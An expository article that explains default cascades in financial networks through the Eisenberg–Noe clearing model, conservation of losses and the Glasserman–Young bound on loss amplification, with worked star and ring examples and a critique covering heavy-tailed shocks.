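# How much can a network amplify an initial loss? Theoretical bounds from finance and their reach to AI agents

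## What does it mean for a financial network to amplify a loss?

A financial network consists of banks, insurers, brokers and similar firms, together with the debts they owe one another. These debts arise when a firm with spare cash lends to one that is short, or when one firm takes on another's risk for a fee. If a borrower cannot repay, its creditors lose money, and a creditor with little capital may then be unable to repay its own debts. Economists call this sequence a default cascade and treat it as a form of systemic risk, the risk that trouble in one part of the financial system brings down much of the rest.

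The first loss in a cascade usually comes from outside the network, such as when households stop paying their mortgages or property prices fall. Some of the damage would therefore happen even if banks never lent to each other, and the loss that their links add is harder to see. *How Likely is Contagion in Financial Networks* (Glasserman and Young, 2013) puts an upper bound on this added loss. The bound holds for any pattern of debts and is low for a wide range of shocks. The same question now arises for AI agents (AI systems that pay, trade, write code or instruct other agents on someone's behalf), because one agent's failure can affect the agents that depend on it.

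The crisis of 2007–08 made the question urgent for finance. *Contagion in Financial Networks* (Glasserman and Young, 2016), a survey of the research that followed, focuses on two firms. The insurer AIG had sold several large banks guarantees on pools of assets, including subprime mortgages. As those assets lost value in 2008, the banks demanded collateral that AIG could not supply, and the US government provided the money to keep the losses from spreading. The investment bank Lehman Brothers went bankrupt. Its failure imposed a direct loss on one money-market fund, and investors then rushed to withdraw money from other such funds, including some with no claim on Lehman. AIG comes closest to the picture of falling dominoes, but the rescue stopped the losses before anyone could see how far they would spread. No one could have calculated this either. The official inquiry found that the Federal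 Reserve and the Treasury had only a partial picture of AIG's obligations, and that before Lehman's bankruptcy "there was no way to know who would be owed how much".

### The balance sheet

Take one member of the network, a node in the language of the field, and label it i. Its outside assets, written cᵢ, are everything it owns apart from claims on other nodes: mortgages, business loans, securities, cash. It also has claims on other nodes. Against these stand its debts, an amount bᵢ to depositors and other creditors outside the network and an amount p̄ᵢⱼ to each other node j. Its total debts are p̄ᵢ = bᵢ + Σⱼ p̄ᵢⱼ. Its net worth is the difference between the two sides:

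wᵢ = cᵢ + Σₖ p̄ₖᵢ − p̄ᵢ

where p̄ₖᵢ is what node k owes to node i. The bar marks a promised amount. The same letter without the bar marks what a node actually pays.

A shock xᵢ destroys anywhere from none to all of a bank's outside assets cᵢ. The bank's net worth absorbs the loss first. If a bank with net worth 10 loses 8, its owners bear the whole loss and its creditors lose nothing. If it loses 25, it has 15 less than it owes and defaults, which here means only that it fails to pay its debts in full.

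Three rules then determine how much each party receives. *Optimal Clearing Payments in a Financial Contagion Model* (Calafiore, Fracastoro and Proskurnikov, 2021) restates them in their standard form. Under limited liability, a node never pays out more than it has, so its owners do not have to cover the shortfall. Under absolute priority, creditors are paid before owners, so a node either pays its debts in full or hands over everything it has. Under the pro rata rule, all creditors of a defaulting node recover the same fraction of their claims.

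The pro rata rule is the most artificial of these, because some real debts are repaid before others. In Glasserman and Young's version, a household with a deposit and a bank with a loan recover the same share of what they are owed, so outsiders absorb part of every default. Glasserman and Young point out that other models, in which outside creditors are paid first, generate more contagion because the losses stay among the banks.

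### A centre and four creditors

In one of their small examples, a central node has outside assets of 150. It owes 100 to outsiders and 10 to each of four peripheral nodes, 140 in all, so its net worth is 10. Each peripheral node has outside assets of 50 and is owed 10 by the central node. It owes 55 to outsiders, so its net worth is 5. The peripheral nodes owe one another nothing.

Suppose a shock reduces the centre's outside assets by 10. The centre then has total assets of 140 and debts of 140, so its owners have lost their whole stake, but it can still pay its creditors in full.

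A shock of 80 leaves the centre with 70, half of what it owes. Outsiders receive 50 instead of 100, and each peripheral node receives 5 instead of 10. A peripheral node then has 50 + 5 = 55 against debts of 55. Its net worth is now zero, but it still pays in full, so the centre is the only one of the five nodes to default.

A shock to the centre of more than 80 makes all five nodes default. Once the centre's net worth of 10 is gone, its creditors bear any further loss in proportion to their claims. Each peripheral node holds 10 of the 140 in claims, so it bears one fourteenth of the further loss, and its buffer of 5 runs out when that loss reaches 70. Adding the 10 that the centre absorbed gives the limit of 80. The four peripheral nodes are identical, so they default together. With a shock of 94, for instance, the centre has 56 left and pays 40 per cent of its debts. Each peripheral node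 then receives 4, has 54 against debts of 55, and defaults. Duarte and Jones (2017), in *Empirical Network Contagion for U.S. Financial Institutions*, use the same five nodes and stress that the peripheral ones fail although the shock did not affect their own outside assets.

Getting there takes a very large shock, more than half of the centre's assets outside the network. The centre owes 100 of its 140 in debts to outsiders, so five sevenths of any shortfall leaves the network at the first step.

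### Clearing payments

In the star-shaped network, a loss travels outward once and stops. Most networks also contain loops, where a loss can come back to the bank where it started. Glasserman and Young's survey gives an example with four banks. Bank C is owed 160 by households and 100 by bank B. It owes 100 to bank A, 100 to bank D and 50 to depositors. If the households pay only 40, C appears to have 140 against debts of 250, so it pays 56 each to A and D. D then has 260 against debts of 300 and pays 130 to A. A has 306 against debts of 360 and pays half of the 306, or 153, to B. B has 183 against debts of 200 and pays half of the 183, or 91.5, to C. But C's 140 included a full payment of 100 from B. C now has at most 131.5, so all the payments must be recalculated.

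Eisenberg and Noe (2001), in *Systemic Risk in Financial Systems*, dealt with this circularity by requiring all payments to be consistent at once. With outside debts written separately, as Glasserman and Young write them, the condition for each node i is

pᵢ = min( p̄ᵢ , cᵢ − xᵢ + Σⱼ pⱼ aⱼᵢ )

Here pᵢ is the total that node i pays, p̄ᵢ is what it owes, and cᵢ − xᵢ is what remains of its outside assets after the shock. The term aⱼᵢ = p̄ⱼᵢ/p̄ⱼ is the share of node j's debts that it owes to node i. Under the pro rata rule, node i receives pⱼaⱼᵢ of the total pⱼ that node j pays, and the sum is what i collects from all the nodes. The second entry in the bracket is therefore everything node i has. A solvent node pays what it owes and an insolvent node pays what it has, so each pays the smaller of the two amounts. Payments that satisfy every node's equation at once are called clearing payments.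 The model is old but still standard. Besting, Hoefer and Huth (2026), in *Computing Tarski Fixed Points in Financial Networks*, call it canonical and note that the European Central Bank has used it in its stress-testing framework.

One can find the solution by first assuming that every node pays in full, then correcting the payments round by round. The first round puts the promised payments p̄ into the right-hand side of the equation, which gives what each node could then pay. Each later round does the same with the amounts from the round before. Payments never rise from one round to the next, because a node that receives less never pays more. They also cannot fall below zero, so they converge to a limit, which satisfies the equation. In the five-node example with a shock of 94, this takes two rounds. The centre's payment drops from 140 to 56 in the first, and each peripheral node's payment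 drops from 55 to 54 in the second.

With the four banks, the corrections never stop, but they shrink quickly. Suppose C has one unit less. It pays 0.4 less to A and 0.4 less to D. D passes half of its loss on to A, which is now down 0.6. A passes half of that to B, and B passes half of its own loss to C. C therefore loses another 0.15, and depositors bear the other 0.85. The first round cost C 8.5, the next costs 1.275, and the whole series adds up to 8.5 / (1 − 0.15) = 10. C ends with 130 and pays 52 to A, 52 to D and 26 to its depositors.

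Glasserman and Young prove that only one set of payments satisfies the equations, under the mild assumption that from every node some chain of debts leads to a node that owes money to outsiders. Their proof starts from Eisenberg and Noe's result that each node's owners end up with the same amount in every solution. So if two solutions differed, the extra that each node paid out in one of them would have to equal the extra it received. The extra money would then stay inside the network, which is impossible because the chains of debt would carry some of it to outsiders. In matrix terms, two different solutions would require the table of shares aᵢⱼ to have an eigenvalue of 1, but under the assumption all its eigenvalues are smaller than 1.

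Glasserman and Young's assumption guarantees a single solution, but without it there can be several. Suppose two banks owe each other 1 and have no outside assets or other debts. The books balance if both pay 1, if both pay a half, or if both pay nothing. Calafiore and colleagues prove that multiple solutions arise only from such closed groups, cut off from the rest of the network and from outside money. Stachurski (2022), in *Systemic Risk in Financial Systems*, proves that there is always exactly one solution under the convention that firms pay nothing when none of them has any cash to begin with. For the two banks, this convention selects the solution in which both pay nothing, whereas calculating payments in rounds that start from full payment would select the one in which both pay 1. Besting and colleagues think the smallest solution is more realistic where no central authority dictates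 payments, since if banks pay out only the cash they already have and then pass on what they receive, their payments rise to it from below.

### Wider and deeper

Glasserman and Young distinguish two ways a network can worsen a loss. Contagion is the spread of default to nodes that the shock did not hit directly. Amplification, in their narrow sense, begins once contagion stops. No more nodes default, but those already in default owe each other money, and their losses keep growing as each lowers its estimate of what it will recover from the others.

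The examples show contagion and deepening separately. In the star, a shock above 80 causes four new defaults but no deepening, because the peripheral nodes have no debts to one another and no losses return to the centre. In the four-bank example, all the banks are in default by the end of the first lap, so contagion is over, but C's assets still fall from 131.5 to 130 in later laps. A count of failed banks would miss this deepening. It would also overstate contagion, since a bank that falls one unit short counts the same as a bank that loses everything.

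For that reason Glasserman and Young measure the network's effect in losses, which include both the widening and the deepening. They compare the linked system with one without links between nodes. Simply deleting the debts between nodes would change the nodes' buffers, and the comparison would mostly reflect those changes. In the star, the centre would have 150 in assets and 100 in debts, so its net worth would rise from 10 to 50. Each peripheral node would have 50 in assets and 55 in debts, so it would be insolvent before any shock.

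So they hold every node's net worth fixed by replacing whatever they remove with a fictitious outside asset or debt. The centre's net debt of 40 to other nodes becomes a fictitious outside debt of 40, which ranks equally with its other debts. Each peripheral node's claim of 10 on the centre becomes a fictitious outside asset of 10, which no shock can affect. Real outside assets stay as they were, and both systems face the same shocks. Without the links, a shock of 94 to the centre leaves it 84 short, as before, and the four peripheral nodes unharmed. In the linked system, all five nodes default and the total shortfall is 88. The links therefore raise the number of defaults from one to five but add only 4 to the shortfall of 84.

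A single shock proves little, though, since a large enough one can topple almost any network. Much earlier work picked a shock by hand and traced its effects. Glasserman and Young instead take a probability distribution over shocks to all nodes at once, and average. The amplification ratio is

R = expected losses in the linked system / expected losses in the system with its internal links removed

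A ratio of 1 means that the links add nothing to losses on average, and a ratio of 1.1 means that they add 10%. The total loss includes the initial shock and the shortfall at every node, so it includes unpaid debts between banks. A narrower measure would leave those write-downs out.

The comparison is limited because it takes balance sheets as given, and Glasserman and Young concede that their framework does not explain why firms lend to one another. Without an interbank market, banks would presumably hold more cash or make fewer long loans, and some would fail because they could not borrow. R measures how the links change losses once the links and the loans are in place, so a regulator cannot use it to judge whether a system without the links would be safer.

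To calculate R exactly, a computer could solve the clearing equation for many shocks and average the results. This would require a full list of who owes what to whom, and Duarte and Jones note that no such public record exists for the United States. Without it, the best one can hope for is an upper limit on R that depends only on facts about each individual node. Glasserman and Young's theorem provides such a limit.

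## Does passing a loss from one firm to another create new loss?

When a shock of 94 hit the centre of the five-node star, the five nodes together fell 88 short of what they owed, compared with 84 in the system without links. The extra 4 does not necessarily mean that the network made anyone poorer. To find out, we have to trace the 94 to the people who finally bear it, who are the owners of the five firms and their creditors outside the network.

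The centre's owners lose their stake of 10. The centre pays 40 per cent of its debts, so its outside creditors lose 60 of their 100. Each peripheral node receives 4 instead of 10, and of this loss of 6 its owners bear 5 and its outside creditors 1. Across the four peripheral nodes, owners lose 20 and outside creditors lose 4. The losses sum to 10 + 60 + 20 + 4 = 94, the size of the shock, so the links changed who lost money but did not add to the total loss.

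### Conservation of losses

The same holds for every network that follows the Eisenberg–Noe rules, and the proof is bookkeeping. Write sᵢ = p̄ᵢ − pᵢ for the shortfall of node i. Before the shock, the owners of node i have its net worth wᵢ. After the shock they keep whatever remains once the node has paid its creditors, eᵢ = cᵢ − xᵢ + Σₖ pₖᵢ − pᵢ, which is zero if the node defaults. The owners' loss is the difference:

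wᵢ − eᵢ = xᵢ + Σₖ sₖaₖᵢ − sᵢ

In words, the owners lose the shock, plus whatever other nodes fail to pay them, minus whatever their own node fails to pay its creditors. Now add this up over all nodes. A unit that node k fails to pay enters once with a minus sign, because k's owners are spared it. If the creditor is another node, the same unit enters again with a plus sign, and the two cancel. Only the unpaid debts to outsiders remain. Since βᵢ is the share of node i's debts that it owes to other nodes, outsiders bear the share 1 − βᵢ of its shortfall, and

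total loss of owners = Σᵢ xᵢ − Σᵢ (1 − βᵢ)sᵢ

The last sum is the total loss of outside creditors. Moving it to the left-hand side shows that the combined losses of owners and outside creditors equal the initial shock.

The proof requires only that everything a node has goes to its creditors or its owners, and that outside assets lose no more than the shock takes from them. It does not depend on the shape of the network or on the pro rata rule. If banks paid some creditors before others, the losses would fall on different people but have the same total. Default costs break the first condition and forced sales break the second, which is why later models with these features can produce new losses.

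Visentin, Battiston and D'Errico (2016), in *Rethinking Financial Contagion*, prove the same result, with the owners' losses expressed as a share of the banks' total net worth. They compare the network to communicating vessels, in which water that overflows one runs into the next and the total amount stays constant. They also quote Eisenberg and Noe's 2001 remark that "the financial system is conservative, neither creating nor destroying value".

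In one example from Visentin and colleagues, a fragile bank has a net worth of 5 and three sturdier banks have 10 each. The fragile bank loses 8 of its outside assets. Its net worth absorbs 5 of that, and its creditors lose the other 3. It owes a fifth of its debts to other banks, so they lose 0.6 and outside creditors lose 2.4. They compare three arrangements of the debts between the four banks, and the total loss is 8 in each. In two of them a single bank bears the whole 0.6, and in the other the three sturdier banks lose 0.2 each.

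Value is also conserved when firms own one another's shares as well as debt. In *Systemic Greeks* (2018), the total value available to outside investors equals the total value of the firms' external assets. In the star network, external assets are worth 350 before the shock, with 30 belonging to owners and 320 to outside creditors. After the shock, external assets are worth 256, all of which goes to outside creditors.

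### The complaint about the model

Visentin and colleagues consider conservation a serious defect in how researchers have used the Eisenberg–Noe model. A study that measures contagion with the model's payments rules out any amplification of the total loss by construction, and in effect treats the banking system as one large bank. They find it worrying that most practitioners relied on this model when they concluded that contagion between banks is unlikely. Eisenberg and Noe designed it to settle payments, under conditions that keep losses as low as possible, and Visentin and colleagues think it unsuited to stress tests. They also rank its losses below those of other contagion models.

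The complaint is correct about the total loss, but the comparison with one large bank goes too far, because one large bank would divide the loss differently. Suppose the shock to the centre of the star is only 45. The centre then pays three quarters of its debts. Its owners lose 10, its outside creditors lose 25, and the owners of the four peripheral nodes lose 2.5 each, so owners bear 20 of the 45. If the five nodes merged, the new bank would have a net worth of 30. Its owners would lose all of that before outside creditors lost anything, so outside creditors would lose only 15. Visentin and colleagues reach the comparison by considering banks that owe nothing to outsiders, in which case the banks' owners necessarily bear all the losses.

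Links between banks can also greatly increase the losses of bank owners while the total loss stays fixed. With a shock of 94 and no links, the centre's owners lose 10 and the other banks' owners lose nothing. With the links, owners lose 30, which is all the net worth in the system. The extra 20 replaces losses that the centre's other creditors would have borne. Visentin and colleagues calculate a limit on this increase. The owners of all banks together lose at most what the shock takes from them directly, plus a share β of each directly hit bank's losses in excess of its net worth. In the star, β is 2/7 and the excess loss is 84, so the limit on the increase is 24. The actual increase is 20, because the peripheral nodes pass 4 on to their own outside creditors.

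So the model does allow contagion. What it excludes is any growth in the combined losses of owners and outside creditors.

### Counting every unpaid debt

Glasserman and Young's amplification ratio can exceed 1 in the same model because their total also includes the debts that banks fail to pay one another. They add up the shortfalls of all the nodes and the part of each shock that the struck node's net worth can absorb.

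When the centre takes a shock of 94, its net worth absorbs 10 and it falls 84 short on its debts. The four peripheral nodes then fall 1 short each. The count is 10 + 84 + 4 = 98, which is 4 more than the owners and outside creditors lose. The centre's shortfall includes 24 owed to the peripheral nodes, which absorb 20 and pass on 4. That 4 is counted first as debt the centre did not pay and again as debt the peripheral nodes did not pay.

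In general, their count exceeds final losses by exactly the amount of loss that failing nodes receive from other nodes and pass on to their own creditors. A loss that passes through a long chain of failing banks is counted at every step.

A loop of debts makes the difference much larger. Glasserman and Young add a ring to the star, in which each peripheral node owes y to the next. Let y be 550. Each peripheral node now owes 605 in total, 55 to outsiders and 550 to one neighbour, and is owed 550 by the other. Its net worth is still 5, so it fails at the same size of shock as before.

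With a shock of 94, the centre's failure again costs each peripheral node 6, and 1 remains once its net worth is gone. But only one eleventh of its debts go to outsiders. It passes ten elevenths of the remaining loss to its neighbour, which has no net worth left either and does the same. Each node's shortfall s therefore satisfies

s = 1 + (10/11)s

so s = 11. Every peripheral node receives a loss of 6 from the centre and 10 from its neighbour, absorbs 5, and passes on 11. Of that 11, 10 goes round the ring and 1 goes to outside creditors, as it did before the ring existed.

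The count becomes 10 + 84 + 44 = 138, but the final losses are still 10 + 60 + 20 + 4 = 94. For any y the count is 98 + 4y/55, so a ring of 5,500 would raise it to 498 without increasing any owner's or depositor's loss.

Glasserman and Young's December 2013 text counts the total loss in two inconsistent ways. Its definition adds the whole shock to all the shortfalls, which for the star gives 94 + 88 = 182. This counts 84 of the shock twice, as a fall in the centre's assets and as the centre's failure to pay. The formula they derive next, and use to prove their theorem, adds only the part of each shock that net worth absorbs to the shortfalls, which gives 98. The theorem also takes the expected loss without links to be the expected shock. This fits only the smaller count, because the definition would give 94 + 84 = 178 for a shock of 94 even without links. The inconsistency does not invalidate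 the theorem, because a later step in the proof replaces the part that net worth absorbs with the whole shock, so the upper limit covers the larger count too.

| What is added up, for a shock of 94 to the centre | No links | Star | Star with ring of 550 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Losses of owners and outside creditors | 94 | 94 | 94 |
| Losses of owners alone | 10 | 30 | 30 |
| Shock absorbed by net worth, plus all shortfalls | 94 | 98 | 138 |
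| Whole shock, plus all shortfalls | 178 | 182 | 222 |

### Whether a debt between banks has a value of its own

Glasserman and Young know that their count attributes losses to the network generously, and they defend it. Transactions between financial institutions, they write, "serve a legitimate purpose and have value", so an unpaid debt between two banks is a loss of value in its own right. Banks bought AIG's guarantees, for example, to protect themselves against a fall in asset prices, and if the guarantor fails, they lose that protection when they need it most. A sum of final losses leaves this out because it counts a unit lost by a strong bank the same as a unit lost by a weak one.

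But the count measures the face value of whatever goes unpaid, not the value of such services. In the ring, each of the four nodes owes 550 and is owed 550, so they could cancel these debts before the shock without changing anyone's net worth. Cancelling them would reduce the count for a shock of 94 from 138 to 98, but each owner and outside creditor would lose exactly as much as with the ring in place. Financial firms do cancel offsetting contracts in this way, and Visentin and colleagues note that market participants are increasingly adopting the practice, which is called compression. Perhaps the ring served some purpose that compression would destroy, but Glasserman and Young do not model the nature of the contracts, so their model cannot distinguish a useful hedge from a pair of debts that cancel out.

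A regulator who cares about final losses would use a different sum. In Jackson and Pernoud (2025), *Optimal Regulation and Investment Incentives in Financial Networks*, the government maximises the total expected returns on the banks' investments, minus bankruptcy costs. An unpaid debt between banks changes this total only through the bankruptcies it causes and the investments it leads banks to choose, so the transfer itself adds no loss.

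Glasserman and Young mention a narrower measure that leaves out unpaid debts between financial firms. For the star, with or without the ring, it gives 10 + 60 + 4 = 74, which is less than the shock. It avoids double counting, but it also omits the 20 that the owners of the peripheral nodes lose. Adding up the losses of owners and outside creditors avoids both errors.

The meaning of a finding that "the network adds little" depends on whose losses are counted. If only the losses of owners and outside creditors are counted, the amplification ratio is exactly 1 for every network and every distribution of shocks. The finding then follows from the accounting and is equally true of fragile and sound systems.

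With Glasserman and Young's count, the finding is somewhat informative. A ratio of 1.02 means that for every 100 of initial loss, failing nodes receive from other nodes an average of 2 in losses that they cannot absorb and have to pass on. The ratio may be low because defaults are rare, or because failing banks owe most of their debts to outsiders, so that losses soon leave the network. But even on this count, the ratio can be low when every bank loses all its net worth. A shock of exactly 80 to the centre of the star wipes out the net worth of all five nodes, yet the count is 10 + 70 = 80, so the ratio is exactly 1.

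## How does the Glasserman–Young bound on expected losses work?

Glasserman and Young limit the amplification ratio R by working out how large it could become under the least favourable pattern of debts. Their answer, Theorem 3 in the December 2013 text, is

R ≤ 1 + Σᵢ δᵢcᵢ / [ (1 − β⁺) Σᵢ cᵢ ]

Here cᵢ stands for the outside assets of node i. The symbol β⁺ ("beta-plus") is the largest financial connectivity in the system, meaning the highest share of its debts that any node owes to other nodes. The probability δᵢ is the chance that a shock to node i's own outside assets uses up its whole net worth, so that the node fails even if all its debtors pay in full. The two sums together form an average default probability in which nodes with more outside assets count for more. With δ̄ for this average, the theorem shortens to

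R ≤ 1 + δ̄ / (1 − β⁺)

A regulator who used observed default rates for δᵢ would err on the cautious side, because those rates include failures caused by contagion, which δᵢ excludes.

The bound assumes that payments follow the Eisenberg–Noe model, including its pro rata rule, and that defaults themselves cost nothing. Every node must owe something to outside creditors, so that β⁺ is below 1, and no node may start with negative net worth. Shocks strike only outside assets and cannot exceed them. Losses as a share of outside assets must follow the same probability distribution at every node, although they may be correlated across nodes. This distribution must also have an "increasing failure rate", a condition from the theory of machine reliability that limits how heavy the tail of large losses can be.

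### From shocks to shortfalls

Take one shock, and let D be the set of nodes that default after it. A node in D falls short by the amount of its own shock, minus its net worth, plus whatever the other failing nodes do not pay it:

sᵢ = xᵢ − wᵢ + Σₖ sₖaₖᵢ

The sum runs over the nodes in D, and aₖᵢ is again the share of node k's debts that it owes to node i. Each shortfall on the right has an equation of the same kind, so we can substitute repeatedly. The first term is each node's loss in excess of its net worth. The second adds the part of that excess that reaches other failing nodes in one step, the third adds the part that reaches them in two steps, and so on. In matrix form this is a geometric series, s = (x − w)(I + A + A² + …), where A holds the shares aₖᵢ among the nodes in D. The series converges because some of the loss passes to outside creditors along the way.

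Adding up the shortfalls of all the failing nodes, and grouping them by where the loss began, gives

total shortfall = Σᵢ (xᵢ − wᵢ) uᵢ

Glasserman and Young call uᵢ the depth of node i. It measures the shortfall that one extra unit of loss at node i creates across all the defaulting nodes. The extra unit makes node i itself fall short by one more unit, and each creditor in D then receives its share and passes it on with its own depth:

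uᵢ = 1 + Σⱼ aᵢⱼuⱼ

In the five-node star, a peripheral node owes money only to outsiders, so its depth is 1. The centre owes 2/7 of its debts to the peripheral nodes, so its depth is 1 + 2/7 = 9/7. A shock of 94 exceeds the centre's net worth by 84. The shock does not hit the peripheral nodes directly, so each contributes −5 to the sum, because its buffer of 5 absorbs part of the loss passed on by the centre. The total is 84 × 9/7 − 4 × 5 = 88, which matches the shortfall calculated from the clearing payments.

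Adding the ring of 550 increases every node's depth. A peripheral node now owes 10/11 of its debts to its neighbour, so its depth u satisfies u = 1 + (10/11)u, which gives u = 11. The centre's depth rises to 1 + (2/7) × 11 = 29/7, or about 4.1. The total shortfall becomes 84 × 29/7 − 4 × 5 × 11 = 128, which again matches the earlier count.

Depth can also be read as the average number of steps a token takes to leave the failing group. The token starts at a failing node and moves at each step to one of the current node's creditors, with probabilities equal to their shares of that node's debts. Glasserman and Young contrast depth with eigenvector centrality, a common measure of a node's importance in a network, which depends on how easily a token reaches the node. The centre of the star always has lower centrality than the peripheral nodes, because no node owes it anything and so the token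 cannot reach it from another node. Yet it is the deepest of the five nodes as long as the ring debts are below 22.

### A ceiling on depth

Depth depends on the exact pattern of debts, and this is where the theorem parts with it. Whatever the pattern, a failing node passes at most a share β⁺ of its shortfall to other nodes. Outside creditors bear the rest, and that part of the loss never comes back. Of one unit of loss, at most β⁺ is still in the network after one step, at most (β⁺)² after two, and

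uᵢ ≤ 1 + β⁺ + (β⁺)² + … = 1 / (1 − β⁺)

Glasserman and Young call 1 − β⁺ the rate of dissipation. The ceiling on depth is about 1.75 when β⁺ is 0.43 and 20 when β⁺ is 0.95. Depth also has a lower limit of 1/(1 − α) if every failing node owes at least a share α of its debts to other failing nodes. Groups of failing nodes that owe more of their debts to each other therefore produce more shortfall for the same initial loss.

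The next simplification concerns nodes that fail only because others did. Their terms (xᵢ − wᵢ)uᵢ are negative, since their buffers absorb losses, and the proof replaces them with zero. The count of losses for a given shock x, which adds what net worth absorbs to all the shortfalls, then satisfies

L(x) ≤ Σᵢ min(xᵢ, wᵢ) + [1 / (1 − β⁺)] Σᵢ (xᵢ − wᵢ)⁺

where the small plus sign after the last bracket means that negative values count as zero. Nothing in this inequality refers to who owes money to whom. It holds for a star, a ring, a complete network or any irregular tangle in which no node's connectivity exceeds β⁺.

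The star illustrates how much the simplifications loosen the bound. For the shock of 94, the right-hand side is 10 + 84 × 1.4 = 127.6, against a true count of 98. Most of the gap comes from ignoring the peripheral nodes' buffers of 20, and the rest from rounding the centre's depth up from 9/7 to 7/5. With the ring of 550, β⁺ is 10/11 and the right-hand side rises to 934, while the true count is 138.

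So the theorem is compatible with the many studies in which the shape of a network matters strongly. Acemoglu, Ozdaglar and Tahbaz-Salehi (2015), in *Systemic Risk and Stability in Financial Networks*, argue that contagion undergoes a kind of phase transition, so that denser links affect stability differently for small and large shocks. In the random networks of *Resilience to Contagion in Financial Networks* (2011), the growth of a small initial group of defaults depends on the number of links into the node that fails first and on the network's susceptibility, q. The growth is proportional to q/(1 − q), which becomes very large as q approaches 1. This is again the sum of a geometric series, but q depends on the pattern of links and on how easily individual nodes fail. The formula counts failed nodes, whereas Glasserman and Young's inequality measures losses in money, and the share of each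 shortfall that passes to outsiders limits how much can keep circulating in the network.

### From one shock to the average

The remaining step uses the failure-rate condition to bound the average of (Xᵢ − wᵢ)⁺, the part of a random shock Xᵢ that exceeds the node's net worth wᵢ. The failure rate of a distribution at x is its density at x divided by the probability of exceeding x. For losses, it is roughly the chance that a loss that has already reached x stops there. If the rate increases with x, a loss becomes more likely to stop as it grows.

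Machines that wear out have lifetimes of this kind, and a used one has on average less life left than a new one. Translated to losses, the average further loss beyond any threshold w is no larger than the average loss from zero:

E[X − w | X ≥ w] ≤ E[X]

If losses are uniform between 0 and 100, for example, the average loss is 50, but losses above 80 exceed 80 by only 10 on average. Exponential losses are the borderline case, because their average excess over any threshold equals the average loss. Normal distributions and all others with a log-concave density also satisfy the condition, and it still holds when shocks are capped at the node's outside assets.

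A shock exceeds net worth with probability δᵢ, and when it does, it exceeds it by E[Xᵢ] at most on average. So the expected excess is at most δᵢE[Xᵢ]. Substituting this into the inequality for L(x), and replacing the part that net worth absorbs with the whole shock, gives

expected losses ≤ Σᵢ E[Xᵢ] + [1 / (1 − β⁺)] Σᵢ δᵢE[Xᵢ]

Without links, the system's expected losses are Σᵢ E[Xᵢ]. Every node loses the same share of its outside assets cᵢ on average, so E[Xᵢ] is proportional to cᵢ. Dividing the bound on expected losses in the linked system by Σᵢ E[Xᵢ] gives the theorem.

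The bound holds however the shocks are correlated. Before taking averages, the proof bounds the loss by a sum of terms, each of which depends on one node's own shock. The average of a sum is the sum of the averages, whether or not the terms are correlated. If each of a hundred banks fails once in a hundred years, their total expected excess is the same whether they fail in different years or all in the same year.

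The last replacement, of absorbed loss by the whole shock, is wasteful. If one keeps the absorbed part as it is, the same argument gives a sharper bound, which Glasserman and Young do not state:

R ≤ 1 + δ̄β⁺ / (1 − β⁺)

This version correctly gives R = 1 when no node owes anything to another, whereas the published one still allows 1 + δ̄.

### What the average conceals

Glasserman and Young illustrate the theorem with β⁺ = 0.43, their estimate for large European banks, and default probabilities of at most 1 per cent. The ratio is at most 1 + 0.01/0.57 = 1.0175, so the links add no more than 1.75 per cent to expected losses. The sharper version would lower that limit to about 0.75 per cent. If β⁺ were 0.95, the published bound would be 1 + 0.01/0.05 = 1.20.

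These are averages over all possible shocks, including the great majority in which no node defaults and the links add nothing. The inequality for L(x) also limits what can happen in a single bad case. Glasserman and Young state their result only for averages, but it follows directly from their proof that, for any shock at all,

L(x) ≤ [1 / (1 − β⁺)] Σᵢ xᵢ

Losses are largest when no buffer absorbs anything and every node passes the maximum share to others. In a ring of banks with almost no net worth, where each bank owes 43 per cent of its debts to the next, a shock of 100 to one bank produces total losses close to 175. The ceiling is the same whether the shock hits one node or is spread over all of them.

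| Largest connectivity β⁺ | Bound on average, δ̄ = 1% | Bound on average, δ̄ = 5% | Ceiling for any single shock |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.43 | 1.0175 | 1.088 | 1.75 |
| 0.80 | 1.05 | 1.25 | 5 |
| 0.95 | 1.20 | 2.00 | 20 |

A hypothetical banking system shows how the same network can look harmless on average but much less so in a crisis. Its identical banks have total outside assets of 10,000, expect to lose 100 a year, and owe 43 per cent of their debts to one another. Losses are exponentially distributed and hit all the banks in equal proportion, so either all of them fail or none does. Their combined net worth must be about 460 for the probability of failure to be 1 per cent, and they restore it to that level after every loss.

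In 99 years out of 100, the owners absorb the whole loss and the links add nothing. In the remaining year the initial loss exceeds 460. Because the exponential distribution is memoryless, the average excess is 100, so the initial loss in such a year averages 560. Every bank is in default and has a depth of exactly 1/0.57, so the excess of 100 becomes a shortfall of about 175. Total losses are 460 + 175 = 635, which is 75 more than without links. Averaged over a century, the extra 75 adds 0.75 a year to expected losses of 100 a year, so R is 1.0075. For the crisis year alone, the ratio is 635/560, or 1.13. In a much rarer year with an initial loss of 2,000, it would be 1.58.

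By the conservation result of Visentin and colleagues, none of the extra 75 is a new loss to owners and outside creditors taken together.

The single-shock ceiling holds for every shock, so it also holds for the average over shocks. R therefore cannot exceed 1/(1 − β⁺), whatever the distribution of losses. Theorem 3 improves on this bound only when the average default probability δ̄ is smaller than β⁺, which is a mild requirement in ordinary times. At β⁺ = 0.43, Theorem 3 lowers the bound from 1.75 to 1.0175, and nearly all of that improvement depends on the failure-rate condition.

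### Heavy tails

The condition fails for losses with a heavy tail, where a loss that has already grown large tends to grow much larger. A convenient example is the shifted Pareto distribution, in which

P(X > x) = (1 + x/θ)^(−α)

θ sets the scale, and a smaller α means a heavier tail. With α = 2 and θ = 10, the average loss is 10, and a bank with net worth of 90 fails with probability (1 + 9)^(−2), which is 1 per cent. Losses above 90 exceed it by 100 on average, ten times the overall average loss, and the proof allows for a further 10.

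In general, the expected excess over net worth for this distribution is δ^(1 − 1/α) times the expected loss, whereas the proof assumes it is at most δ times the expected loss. With δ at 1 per cent and α = 2, the factor is 0.1 instead of 0.01. Using the correct factor in the rest of the argument, with β⁺ at 0.43, raises the bound from 1.0175 to about 1.18. The corrected bound is 1.08 for a lighter tail (α = 3) and 1.38 for a heavier one (α = 1.5).

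A bank cannot lose more than its outside assets, which cuts off the extreme end of the tail. Even with this cap, if outside assets are 1,800, twenty times the bank's net worth of 90, the average further loss beyond 90 is 9.5 times the average loss.

With these capped Pareto losses, the bound itself can fail, not just its proof. If the identical banks in the earlier example suffer such losses, all in the same proportion, the true ratio is about 1.07, well above the 1.0175 that the theorem would allow. The default probability is still 1 per cent, and every other premise of the theorem holds.

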